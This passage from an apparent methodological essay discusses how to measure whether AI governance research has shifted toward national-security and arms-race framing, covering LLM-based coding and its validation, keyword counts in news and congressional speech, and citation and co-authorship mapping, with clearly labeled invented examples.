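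The program barely separated the two security goals. The team had picked 20 of the documents as models of safety and security policy, and these averaged 54.7 out of 100 on national security and 53.3 on safety and security. Cybersecurity accounts for much of the overlap. The national security rubric gives 20 percent of its weight to protecting critical infrastructure and 15 percent to cyber defense, while the safety and security rubric gives 15 percent to cybersecurity. State-sponsored attacks should count under national security and other technical weaknesses under safety and security, but many documents do not say who the attacker is.

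This overlap also explains why the three coding methods gave different results mostly for the two security labels. The team sorted 883 more documents by their highest score, using the embeddings and the language models GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 separately, and the results for the other three goals were broadly similar. A study of AI governance research that used the two security labels could therefore find a shift toward national security with one method and not with another. A better codebook would make cybersecurity its own category and record whether the paper names a state as the attacker.

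Carvão and colleagues warn that their scores measure only whether a topic is present, not whether a provision promotes it, restricts it or makes exemptions. A paper against export controls could therefore score as high on national security as one in favor of them. Small differences between scores also mean little. Most of the similarity scores fell between 40 and 65, which the team suspects is partly because embeddings compress similarities into a narrow range.

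### Language models

A language model can follow a codebook, so a researcher can ask it whether an author endorses a framing or criticizes it. Kunjar and colleagues tested how well models do this kind of coding. They defined seven frames in the mpox coverage, including failures of public health agencies and "global relations", which covered both calls for international cooperation and calls to put national interests first. Two of the researchers coded 100 articles, discussed their differences and coded them again. The kappa scores in the table measure how well the two coders agreed with each other and how well each program agreed with one coder's final labels.

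| Coder | Is the article about mpox? | Seven frames, average | "Global relations" frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| People, after discussion | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Simple word-based program | 0.90 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The best model identified the frames slightly better than people did in their first round, but much worse than people did after discussion. The open-weight models Llama and GPT-OSS assigned frames to many articles that did not contain them. In a study of AI governance research, such errors would inflate the measured amount of security framing. The international relations frame, the closest of the seven to national security, was among the hardest for both people and models to identify.

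These models are now old. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models, some as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and reached a more favorable conclusion. All but the oldest agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nakamura, Tan and Yean deliberately coded without discussing hard cases, so their human benchmark is comparable to the first round in the mpox study, where the best model also did about as well as people. A current model can probably replace a careful first reader, but neither study tested whether the newest models can match people who have talked through their disagreements.

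Models also tend to have trouble with the same texts that people do. In the tasks where people agreed more, models matched a given person's label about 89 percent of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66 percent when they did not. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend running several models and having people read the texts on which the models disagree.

The wording of the question also affects the scores. When Carvão and colleagues used six commercial models to apply their rubrics, some gave nearly all the points to a document's main subject. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both scored the European Union's Digital Markets Act at 100 for antitrust, and at 2.5 and 0 respectively for industrial policy. The embeddings gave 50 and 39. Such a model could give a paper on labor markets a security score of zero, even if its last chapter was about competition with China.

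Asking for evidence makes such omissions easier to find. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, used GPT-5.2 to identify risks and provide a supporting quotation and a confidence rating for each. A human reviewer then used this evidence to decide which risks each company had acknowledged.

### Checking the coder and correcting its errors

To validate any coder, two people should independently label a random sample of the papers and settle their differences. The researcher can then compare the coder's labels with theirs. The percentage of matching labels is a poor guide if few papers belong to the category. When Nakamura and colleagues repeated a search for texts that treat climate change as a security issue, any two of them gave the same label 87.3 percent of the time on average. Yet their alpha was only 0.431, because fewer than 14 percent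 of the labels were positive. Two people who each picked 13 percent of the texts at random would agree on about 77 percent of all the texts, so 87 percent is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Threat-based framing may be just as rare in AI governance research. Human coders for *Unmitigated?* had similar trouble agreeing on AI risks in company documents, with kappas between 0.43 and 0.72.

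The validation sample also provides two rates that the researcher can use to correct the result. Sensitivity is the proportion of real security papers that the coder labels as security papers. Specificity is the proportion of other papers that the coder rightly leaves out. The share that the coder reports is a mixture of correct labels and false ones:

Observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

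Solving for the true share gives:

True share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct disease rates for testing errors, can also correct the share of papers labeled as security papers for coding errors. Suppose that a coder with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 labels 24 percent of papers as security papers. The true share is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.14 / 0.75, which is about 19 percent. In a sample of 1,000 papers, this coder would correctly label 159 of the 187 real security papers and wrongly add 81 of the other 813, for a total of 240.

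The correction is only as reliable as the validation sample. If that sample has 240 papers that are not about security, a measured specificity of 0.90 is uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction. A specificity of 0.86 would put the true share at 14 percent, and 0.94 would put it at 23 percent. False positives matter this much because most papers are not about security, so even a low error rate among them adds many wrong labels.

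The formula also assumes that every paper has a correct label. For papers where careful readers could defend either label, Nakamura and colleagues propose a range. The lower end excludes all the ambiguous papers from the category, and the upper end includes them all. If 72 of 400 papers are clearly security papers and another 40 are ambiguous, the share is between 18 and 28 percent. People who disagree about how to label the 40 could still accept that range.

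### From shares to a trend

If a coder's error rates stay the same over time, they make a real change look smaller. In the invented field, the security share rose from 24 to 46 percent. If those figures came from the coder just described, the corrected shares are 19 and 48 percent, a rise of 29 points instead of 22.

If error rates change between periods, the observed share of security papers can change even when the true share does not. Suppose the true share stays at 20 percent and sensitivity stays at 0.85, but specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.85 because more authors now use "security" to mean protecting AI systems against tampering. The observed share then rises from 21 to 29 percent, an eight-point increase that would exceed a five-point threshold. A study therefore needs a separate validation sample for each period. It should also use the same version of a model for all the papers and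 present them in random order, without dates or the names of employers, since a coder who sees "CSET" on a title page may expect the paper to be about security.

The researcher must also choose a denominator. Schäfer and colleagues found that climate articles with security language grew from 0.09 percent of everything the newspapers they studied published between 1996 and 2006 to 0.57 percent between 2007 and 2010. As a share of articles on climate change, they grew by only 8.7 percent. Most of the sixfold increase came from newspapers writing more about the climate. Similarly, the share of AI security papers in all policy research would mainly reflect the growth of interest in AI. The critics' claim is about AI governance research, so the right denominator is all AI governance papers from the same period.

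## Counting arms-race language

Arms-race language describes AI development as a contest between rivals, using terms such as "arms race", "supremacy" or "Sputnik moment". It is easier to count than security framing in general, because a computer can search for the terms. The largest counts come from two studies of news articles, both by CSET, one of the centers whose influence the critics dispute. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for AI governance research, so the evidence about researchers' own vocabulary is mostly examples.

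### Two studies of the news

For *Mainframes* (2020), CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the magazine Foreign Affairs. It was looking for what it called the competition frame, which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. The actors could be companies or governments, and the race did not have to be military, so "battle for talent" counted as well as "arms race".

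The number of articles using the arms-race frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. CSET took the later decline as a sign that reporting had become more varied and sophisticated. CSET also recorded why each article used the frame, and found that most used it to explain the state of the world, though a growing share used it to argue for a change in policy or to criticize the frame itself. In the United States, the people most often associated with arguing for policy change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

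The second study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), covered 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI, and 3,207 of the AI articles used at least one of four frames.

| Frame | AI appears as | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between governments or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
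| World without work | A replacement for human labor | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | A source of enormous wealth | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | Weapons that choose their own targets | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The competition frame appeared more often in 2020 because newspapers and wire services were writing far more about AI. That year's 728 articles account for some 43 percent of all uses of the frame. If they were 1.3 percent of the year's total, then about 56,000 articles mentioned AI in 2020, nearly half of the nine-year total. The other 974 uses were spread over roughly 70,000 articles from 2012 to 2019, a share of about 1.4 percent. An AI article from 2020 was therefore no more likely to use the frame than one from the previous eight years taken together.

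In this larger sample, too, the share peaked in 2015. It then fell and leveled out, but stayed above its 2012 level, so the direction of the trend depends on the starting year. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that a hardening of specialist foreign policy writing between 2012 and 2015 may have spread to general audiences. The evidence for this is thin, because the general outlets should then have peaked later, but both samples peaked in the same year.

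The phrase "AI arms race" probably did not produce the 2015 peak. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2018 that Google had returned fewer than 300 results for it before 2016. Talk of competition over AI seems to have preceded the military metaphor. The killer robots frame, another kind of security talk, was almost as common as competition in 2015, when campaigners were pressing for a ban on autonomous weapons. People who use this frame often want to ban or control such weapons on behalf of humanity. By 2020 it was the least common of the four frames.

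### What the search rule caught

Imbrie and colleagues counted an article if "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appeared within 20 characters (three or four words) of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle", "competition", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". This rule catches "Google faces AI competition from Microsoft", which has nothing to do with national security, and misses "China has made artificial intelligence a priority, and Washington now speaks of an arms race", because the terms are too far apart.

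Business rivalry seems to account for much of the total. AI companies made up 36 percent of the organizations mentioned in articles with the competition frame, while foreign governments made up 1.4 percent. Google was mentioned most often. Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge that the frame covers both geopolitical and commercial contests and suggest that later studies separate the two. Until then, the 1,702 uses are an upper limit on how many articles in this search describe a race between states.

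The search also missed many articles. The team read 250 articles that mentioned AI but had not matched any frame, and found six that should have matched. At that rate (2.4 percent), the search missed about 2,900 of the more than 122,000 unmatched articles, almost as many as the 3,207 it found. Because the sample was small, the real number could be anywhere from about 1,100 to 6,300. These errors would not distort the trend if they were equally common every year, but the team checked them only for all years combined.

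Another problem is that much of the sample is not journalism. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases for paying clients, supplied 22 percent of the uses of the competition frame (380 of 1,702) but 28 percent of all the articles about AI, so its releases used the frame less often than the average article. Imbrie and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of several sources.

| Source | Share of AI articles | Uses of the competition frame | Approximate rate of use |
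|---|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire | 28% | 380 | 1.1% |
| PRWeb (press releases) | 10% | 99 | 0.8% |
| Business Wire (press releases) | 5% | 30 | 0.5% |
| Forbes | 6% | 230 | 3.1% |
| The New York Times | 3% | 105 | 2.8% |

Leaving out the three press release services would raise the overall rate from about 1.4 to 1.7 percent. It might also change the trend. If press releases made up a growing part of the database after 2015, the frame's share would have fallen even if journalists had used it as often as before. Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for changes in the database's sources. Their sample also lacks The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) covers The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, but its purpose was to compare how the two papers portrayed the contest between China and the United States.

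CSET has a stake in these results, because the finding that race language had peaked as a share of coverage by 2015 helps defend it against Jacobin's charge that it promoted the idea of an arms race. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner, who now runs the center, describes its core mission as intellectually independent research based on evidence and data. The result is hard to attribute to self-interest, since the peak came four years before CSET opened in 2019 and the team published its search code for others to check. *Mainframes* also warned that the arms-race narrative could inhibit cooperation and lead great powers to neglect safety. CSET staff could believe this and still recommend export controls that intensified the rivalry, so the studies do not rebut Jacobin's complaint about CSET's policy advice.

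### Companies and Congress since 2025

CSET's counts end two years before ChatGPT. The best collection of more recent texts is the 10,068 responses that the White House published after asking the public in early 2025 what its AI Action Plan should contain. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri quotes several companies' responses to show that they used rivalry with China to argue against regulation. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described "a global AI competition", and Anthropic supported efforts to strengthen American "dominance".

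None of these three phrases contains the words "arms race". CSET's rule would match Google's and probably neither of the others, though OpenAI's is the most hostile. Counting references to China would easily catch OpenAI's response, in which Transformer found more than 30, with at least one in every policy proposal. But a paper about cooperation with Beijing could mention China just as often. Abiri chose the quotations to support a legal argument and did not count anything, so the quotations show that leading companies used this language in 2025 but not whether they used it more than before.

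Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, came closer to a count by having Google's model Gemini 1.5 Flash classify all the responses. They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague and assigned up to two of six worldviews to each of the rest. One worldview, "National Security Hawk", covers comments about a global AI race, but also about cyberwarfare, export controls and defense. The instructions list "compete with China" as a typical phrase of another group, the "Accelerationists", who want faster development and less regulation. Gemini could therefore put a response with race language in either group, and could label a response "National Security Hawk" even if it had none. In a preliminary test, Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 85 percent of the worldview labels.

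Someone could count the phrases directly in the responses, all of which NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, has posted with a filter for type of respondent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations into a searchable database, which it describes as a tool for finding policy ideas. The original texts would be better for counting, because authors tend to mention the race when they justify a recommendation, and an extract may leave the justification out. Research centers also responded, and Just Security reported that CSET, CNAS and another group, CDT, all stressed that the United States should stay at the frontier of open-source models in the AI race against China. That is relevant to the critics' claim, but a coder would have to check whether the word "race" comes from the centers or from the summary.

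Members of Congress from both parties now routinely use race language. *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (Roll Call, April 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told a January session that the country "is in an AI arms race with China". The session was about waiving environmental rules for mineral refineries. Other Republicans cited the race to argue for coal power and lighter regulation. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, cited it to attack the Trump administration for allowing some chip exports to China.

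These examples show how little one can infer about a speaker's policy from the phrase. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer quoted by Roll Call, accepts that the competition is real but says people use the narrative to "unlock" other policies that they should defend on their merits. Race language is also older than some accounts suggest. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a national AI plan, but Senator Ted Cruz warned about ceding leadership to China and Russia at a hearing in the fall of 2016.

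The language continued through the summer of 2026. *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reports remarks from June about a race with no end date. In July, Representative Brian Babin's opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), called for winning the race. A search of newspapers would count Babin's article as press coverage, although a politician wrote it, just as CSET's search counted companies' press releases as news.

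Roll Call's reporting is good evidence that the phrase is common, but not of how fast its use grew or whether it grew faster than talk about China in general. Zhang (2026), in *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, found that bills mentioning China made up a larger share of all legislation in the second half of 2025 than before. A study of AI race language in Congress should therefore use other talk about China as a comparison. If both rose equally, the cause is more likely to be the wider rivalry than anything AI policy researchers wrote.

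### Using the phrase and mentioning it

A word search for "AI arms race" counts both a senator's statement that "we must win the AI arms race" and a scholar's argument that the phrase is a bad metaphor. Philosophers call the first "use" and the second "mention." Failing to separate them probably causes a larger error in research than in news, because scholars spend so much time criticizing one another's terms.

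A search of titles would count some papers that argue against arms-race language as evidence that researchers had adopted it. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published a paper on the dangers of race rhetoric called *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. Its title alone would satisfy CSET's rule, because "strategic advantage" comes ten characters after "AI". Abiri lists six works that challenge the arms-race narrative, and all six have "race" in their titles, including Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory*. The article by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding also has the word in its title, *Beyond the AI Arms Race*.

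Quotations can be harder to classify. The critics Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, quote Senator Chuck Schumer, who told the Senate in early 2025 that people were calling the release of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, AI's "Sputnik moment". Schumer was repeating other people's phrase, but he plainly agreed with it, since he also called the release a wake-up call. Quotation marks are therefore not enough to show that a speaker rejects a phrase.

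Other cases fall between using arms-race language and criticizing it. Representative Blake Moore complained at a January hearing that "we've got to win the AI race with China" had become commonplace, but he was worried that Congress lacked a strategy, not that there was no race. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race"?* puts the question to two specialists. Some people believe in the race but want to slow it down. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling senators that testing should happen at regular checkpoints "as companies race to be the first". Amodei uses the word in his own voice, about companies, to argue for safeguards.

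*Mainframes* partly solved this problem by making critique a separate category, but its largest category, explanation, still combines articles that assert a race with articles that report someone else's belief in one. A study of research papers would need finer distinctions.

| What the author does | Example | Evidence that the author adopted arms-race language? |
|---|---|---|
| Says there is a race between states and wants to win it | Babin's opinion article | Yes |
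| Says there is a race and wants to slow it or make it safer | Amodei on testing | Only if the rivals are states, and in a separate total |
| Reports that others see a race | A news story about a hearing | No, unless the author endorses the claim |
| Denies that there is a race, or criticizes the term | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | No |

### Making the missing count

Stone's project comes closest to measuring academics' language. It sorted the metaphors in 300,000 words about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States by type of speaker. Industry speakers consistently used the metaphor of a race, while academics and advocates used many metaphors, including war, journeys and ecosystems, with no consistent favorite. This suggests that academics had not adopted industry's preference for the race metaphor by mid-2024. But much of the material came from committee meetings rather than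 publications, and Stone presented the result in a talk that did not compare earlier and later years.

A count for research publications could start with a random sample of AI governance papers from 2018 and 2019 and another from 2025 and 2026, both drawn without using security terms. The researcher would first delete the reference lists, since any paper that cites Scharre contains the words "arms race", and then run a deliberately broad search for passages that mention AI in the same sentence as words for racing, dominance, supremacy or overtaking a rival. A coder who had passed the checks described in the previous section would read each passage with its surrounding paragraph and record whether the rivals are states, companies or unspecified, and which row of the table above fits the author. Finally, the researcher would read some papers that the search did not flag, to estimate how many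 it missed.

Suppose the results were as follows.

| Invented result | 2018 and 2019 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample | 400 | 400 |
| Papers with any race language about AI | 60 (15%) | 140 (35%) |
| Papers that assert a race between states in the author's own voice | 40 (10%) | 52 (13%) |
| Papers that only report or criticize such language, or mean companies | 20 (5%) | 88 (22%) |

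A simple search would show a rise of 20 percentage points, but the proportion of authors who adopted the language rose by only three, which is below the five-point threshold suggested earlier. A critic could reasonably object that the other papers also matter, since scholars who spend their time rebutting the arms race are not writing about labor or privacy. That objection is about topics, and the second row of the table would provide evidence for it. The study should also report race passages per 10,000 words to account for differences in paper length.

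Researchers could run the same procedure on congressional hearings for comparison. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 32,697 hearings held by 86 committees from January 1997 to January 2024, nearly all with transcripts. It lists members and witnesses, counts how often each member speaks and identifies who wrote the prepared statements. These details matter because much of the language in hearings comes from outside Congress. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that the 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Counting their words together with the senators' would attribute companies' vocabulary to Congress.

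Hearing titles cause a similar problem. The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party", so the phrase would appear on the transcript's title page even if no witness used it. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, Brian Mast calls it a fact that the AI arms race affects American military competitiveness with China. A coder should record Mast's remarks as a use and ignore the title page.

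Keyword searches can return many irrelevant sentences, as Hiray and colleagues found when they tested their dataset on energy policy. They filtered the Energy and Commerce Committee's hearings for energy terms and drew 50 sentences from each year between 2001 and 2020. Two people labeled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 1,000 sentences, 291 were irrelevant to energy policy despite containing energy terms. A search for "race" would probably do worse, since members of Congress also use the word when talking about elections and ethnicity.

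CoCoHD covers the 2018 and 2019 baseline but stops about eighteen months before the White House published the Action Plan in July 2025. Transcripts can take months or years to appear, and Hiray and colleagues found none for the Energy and Commerce committee in 2021 and 2022, when it favored video. Later material includes the official transcript of a June 2025 hearing, where the chairman spoke of staying ahead "in this defining race" (U.S. Congress, 2025). A researcher could extend the dataset with Hiray and colleagues' published code and add transcripts from committee websites.

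A researcher could use both counts to compare when race language rose. If it rose in papers and researchers' testimony before it rose in members' own remarks, that would fit the critics' account of think tanks persuading politicians. If members started first, as Cruz's 2016 warning suggests they may have, researchers more likely picked up the language from Washington.

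## Mapping the field by keywords, citations and co-authors

Researchers can avoid phrases like "arms race" and still take most of their evidence from defense think tanks. A word count would miss this, but reference lists and author names can reveal it. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, turns such records into networks in which the points are keywords, papers or people, and a line joins any two that have something in common.

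| Map | What joins two points | Pattern that would suggest securitization |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword co-occurrence | Authors listed both keywords on the same paper | "Governance" appears less with "ethics" and "privacy" and more with "deterrence" and "export controls" |
| Co-citation | Later papers cite both works | Governance papers increasingly cite security studies alongside the field's standard works |
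| Bibliographic coupling | Two papers have references in common | Papers on labor or privacy come to share references with security papers |
| Co-authorship | Two people wrote a paper together | Governance researchers write more often with staff of security-oriented centers |

The references that two papers share stay fixed after publication, but their co-citation links can grow as new papers cite both. A co-citation map of 2018 and 2019 should therefore use only citations made by the end of 2019. Otherwise, a 2018 article on AI standards could be grouped with security works because security scholars began citing it in 2025.

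Mapping programs also divide a network into clusters, whose members have more links with one another than with the rest. Growing links between security works and papers on other subjects would support the critics better than a large security cluster. A large cluster would not be enough because specialists in military AI may mostly cite one another while everyone else works as before. The simplest measure of these links is a security citation share, the proportion of all references in AI governance papers that go to security journals and security-oriented centers.

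### A keyword map built on the EU AI Act

*AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, by four researchers in South Korea, comes closest to a keyword map of the whole field. In October 2024 they searched Web of Science and found more than 220,000 papers on AI, of which about 6,000 also mentioned governance or regulation. They added search terms for the kinds of AI system that the Act prohibits or treats as high-risk, which left 1,048 results. After reading titles and abstracts, they discarded 490 as barely relevant and removed duplicates from the rest, leaving 510 papers.

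Education was the largest category, with 186 of the 558 results. The team then ranked the 1,478 keywords that authors gave their papers by weighted degree centrality. This score adds up a keyword's links to other keywords, with more weight for pairs that often appear together. Education came first (121), followed by ethics (103), ChatGPT (101), regulation (99), governance (83) and privacy (77). No military or national security term made the top 20. The program found five clusters, which the team labeled education, ethics, generative AI, digital environments (such as virtual reality) and governance.

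These results are weak evidence against the critics because the search terms made them almost inevitable. To be included, a paper had to contain a term such as "child", "facial recognition", "education" or "employment" as well as the words for AI and governance. Most articles on chip exports or autonomous weapons would not meet this requirement. The 510 papers are less than a tenth of the 6,000, and nobody mapped the rest.

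The Act's categories leave out so much security work because Article 2(3), in the text published by the Council of the European Union, exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept that wording in the current *Article 2*. Because of the word "exclusively", a system that serves both an army and a hospital is not exempt. The Act also covers policing, border control and critical infrastructure, and national security is hard to distinguish from public security, according to an article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law. The categories therefore did capture some security research, including papers on cybersecurity for transport systems.

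The Korean team calls the military and malicious use of AI highly underexplored, but its sample is poor evidence for that because the team never searched for the subject. *The State of Artificial Intelligence Research in the Context of National Security*, another bibliometric study, analyzed 94 works from the same database and identified seven areas of focus. But much of that research concerns using AI for surveillance, cyber defense or military operations, and a study of security research alone cannot show what share of AI governance research concerns security.

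The word "regulation" probably inflated the education cluster as well. "Self-regulation", psychologists' term for how students manage their own studying, was the 13th most central keyword, and "self-regulated learning" was among the most frequent. Some of these papers are therefore about study habits rather than rules for AI. Finally, the team combined all years in one network, which could not show whether the field had moved even if the sample were perfect.

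### Safety and ethics researchers

Maps of collaboration have concentrated on a different division, between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either topic from 102,329 papers at 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They associate safety with catastrophic risks and loss of control, and ethics with bias and other present harms. They then classified each paper by counting its keyword matches in a list of 114 safety terms and a list of 102 ethics terms.

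Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of co-author ties were between people in the same category. This overstates the separation between the camps, because 51 percent of these authors had work that matched both lists.

Roytburg and Miller also tested how much of the pattern could be due to chance by randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels while keeping the co-author ties. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two camps, which the pair present as a sign that contact depends on a few people. The figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide. Only 16.9 percent of safety and ethics authors could reach each other through five or fewer ties, compared with 21.5 percent under shuffled labels, which is better evidence of separation.

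A study of securitization could use the same test with different labels, classing authors as either staff of security-oriented centers or governance researchers. If the two groups wrote together no more often than they would if the labels were shuffled, and this had not changed since 2018, co-authorship would give the critics little support. The critics could still be right about influence, because a law professor can rely on CSET's reports for years without writing with anyone there. Co-authorship data would miss that influence, though Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because citations are a noisy signal of intellectual exchange.

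*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning. It left out journals, company reports and preprints. Safety grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook ethics. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. These results support the complaint that catastrophic risks are gaining attention relative to present harms. They are of little use for measuring a shift toward national security, because the study has no category for it and its safety category combines weapons and misuse with AI systems that escape human control. Silva and Oduro call the definitions of these categories their main design decision.

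No published map appears to isolate a national security cluster within AI governance research. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports an earlier survey that found five clusters in research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Governance was one of them, and none was about security. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety*, which draws on Scopus records up to June 2025, describes technical clusters alongside ethical governance and long-term risk. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied co-authorship in 1.4 million AI papers and describe the years since 2022 as "strategic bifurcation", but their study covers AI research as a whole.

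Research that evaluates AI systems on foreign policy tasks, such as negotiation and crisis response, is a narrow security topic and seems to be rare. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 such papers. It did not look for papers on export controls or rivalry with China, which are closer to the critics' concerns.

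A researcher could look for a security cluster with a method from CSET's *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*. The method starts with an organization's published papers and finds where they fall on CSET's Map of Science, which groups the world's academic literature by citation patterns. Applying it to GovAI's papers from each period would show whether they had moved closer to security research. But the map covers academic literature, so it probably leaves out most of what CSET itself publishes.

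### Reports missing from citation indexes

Citation indexes mostly cover journals, books and conference papers. They may record that a journal article cited a think-tank report, but they usually lack the report's own references. Hatz had to search the web as well as Web of Science and Scopus to find reports, white papers and policy briefs that compared AI with nuclear technology. This is a serious gap for testing the critics' claim, because many of the institutions they accuse publish mainly in reports.

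Officials also rely on such reports. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined which policy documents American government bodies cite. Cited documents that drew on scientific research came from think tanks more often than from other government bodies or international organizations, while those that cited no science usually came from other government bodies.

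Kim, Furnas and Wang used Overton, a database of policy documents that records citations between them. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* that Overton held about 17.5 million documents in June 2025. Think tanks made up 1,244 of its 2,534 sources but supplied only 6.0 percent of the documents, or roughly a million. Overton detected references to scholarly work in 31.0 percent of the think-tank documents and to other policy documents in 38.0 percent. A citation map would therefore leave out many reports, either because they have no references or because Overton failed to match their references.

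Overton could also create a false trend. It identifies a policy reference by matching it with a document already in its database, so it finds more references as it adds documents. If governance reports cited CSET equally often in 2020 and 2025, but Overton held half of CSET's reports in 2020 and nearly all of them in 2025, recorded citations to CSET would almost double.

Kim and colleagues had to rule out this kind of error when they studied political polarization. They labeled think tanks as left-leaning, right-leaning or non-ideological and measured how often each group cited its own side between 1998 and 2021. Left-leaning think tanks cited their own side more over time, while the other two groups showed no clear trend. Removing all citations involving organizations that had newly appeared in the database barely changed the result.

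A study of AI governance could label think tanks by mission instead of ideology and follow citations between security-oriented centers and other organizations. Removing newcomers would need more care, because some, like CSET in 2019, were newly founded, not just newly added to Overton. If new centers caused the shift, as Jacobin argues, removing them would remove the evidence for it. The researcher should report results with and without the newcomers, and check when Overton began collecting each center's reports.

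A smaller study could build its own list. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracked AI policy papers from 36 organizations, including CSET, CNAS and the RAND Corporation, but also the AI Now Institute and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which are not security-oriented. Extracting references from a few dozen organizations' reports is manageable, and the researcher would know exactly which documents were missing.

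### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has collected the references from all AI governance papers and reports published in 2019 and 2025, with these invented results.

| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All references | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| References to security journals and centers | 600 | 4,800 |
| Security citation share | 6% | 12% |
| Security outlets' share of the recent literature on technology and public policy | 3% | 4.5% |
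| Citation share divided by literature share | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Security references grew eightfold while total references grew fourfold, so the security citation share only doubled, from 6 to 12 percent. Security publishing also grew faster than the surrounding literature, which gave researchers more security work to cite. In 2019, they cited security work at twice its share of the literature. If that ratio had held, the security citation share would still have risen to 9 percent. Growth in security publishing therefore accounts for three points of the six-point increase, and a stronger preference for citing security work accounts for the other three.

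AI governance research could also be compared with other fields. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) uses a measure called relative citational prominence, which compares how much one field cites another with the average across 23 fields. If economists and lawyers had increased their citations of security work just as much, the shift would not be specific to AI governance.

These adjustments work well for testing the charge that researchers changed their habits. They work less well for the charge that funders built new security-oriented centers, because they treat those centers' output as background growth, so the researcher should also publish the unadjusted share. Averaging the share across papers would also help, because otherwise one report with a thousand footnotes could count as much as fifty ordinary articles.

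A citation may also be a criticism. *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature* (2021) used phrases in citing sentences to find disagreement across more than four million publications. Research summarized in *Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022) found the most disagreement in the social sciences and humanities and the least in mathematics and computer science. Critical citations are therefore probably more common in AI governance research, which includes much law and political science, than in technical work on AI. Criticism in ordinary papers is often subtle, as *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) notes, so a phrase search will miss some of it, and someone has to read a sample of the citing sentences from each year.

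Suppose that in the invented field, 5 percent of the security citations in 2019 and 25 percent in 2025 were made to criticize the cited work. Without those citations, the share rises from 5.7 to 9.0 percent. The growth of security publishing alone would have raised it to about 8.6 percent, so less than half a percentage point of the original six-point increase would remain as evidence that researchers relied more on security work.

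## Following the money to security-oriented centers

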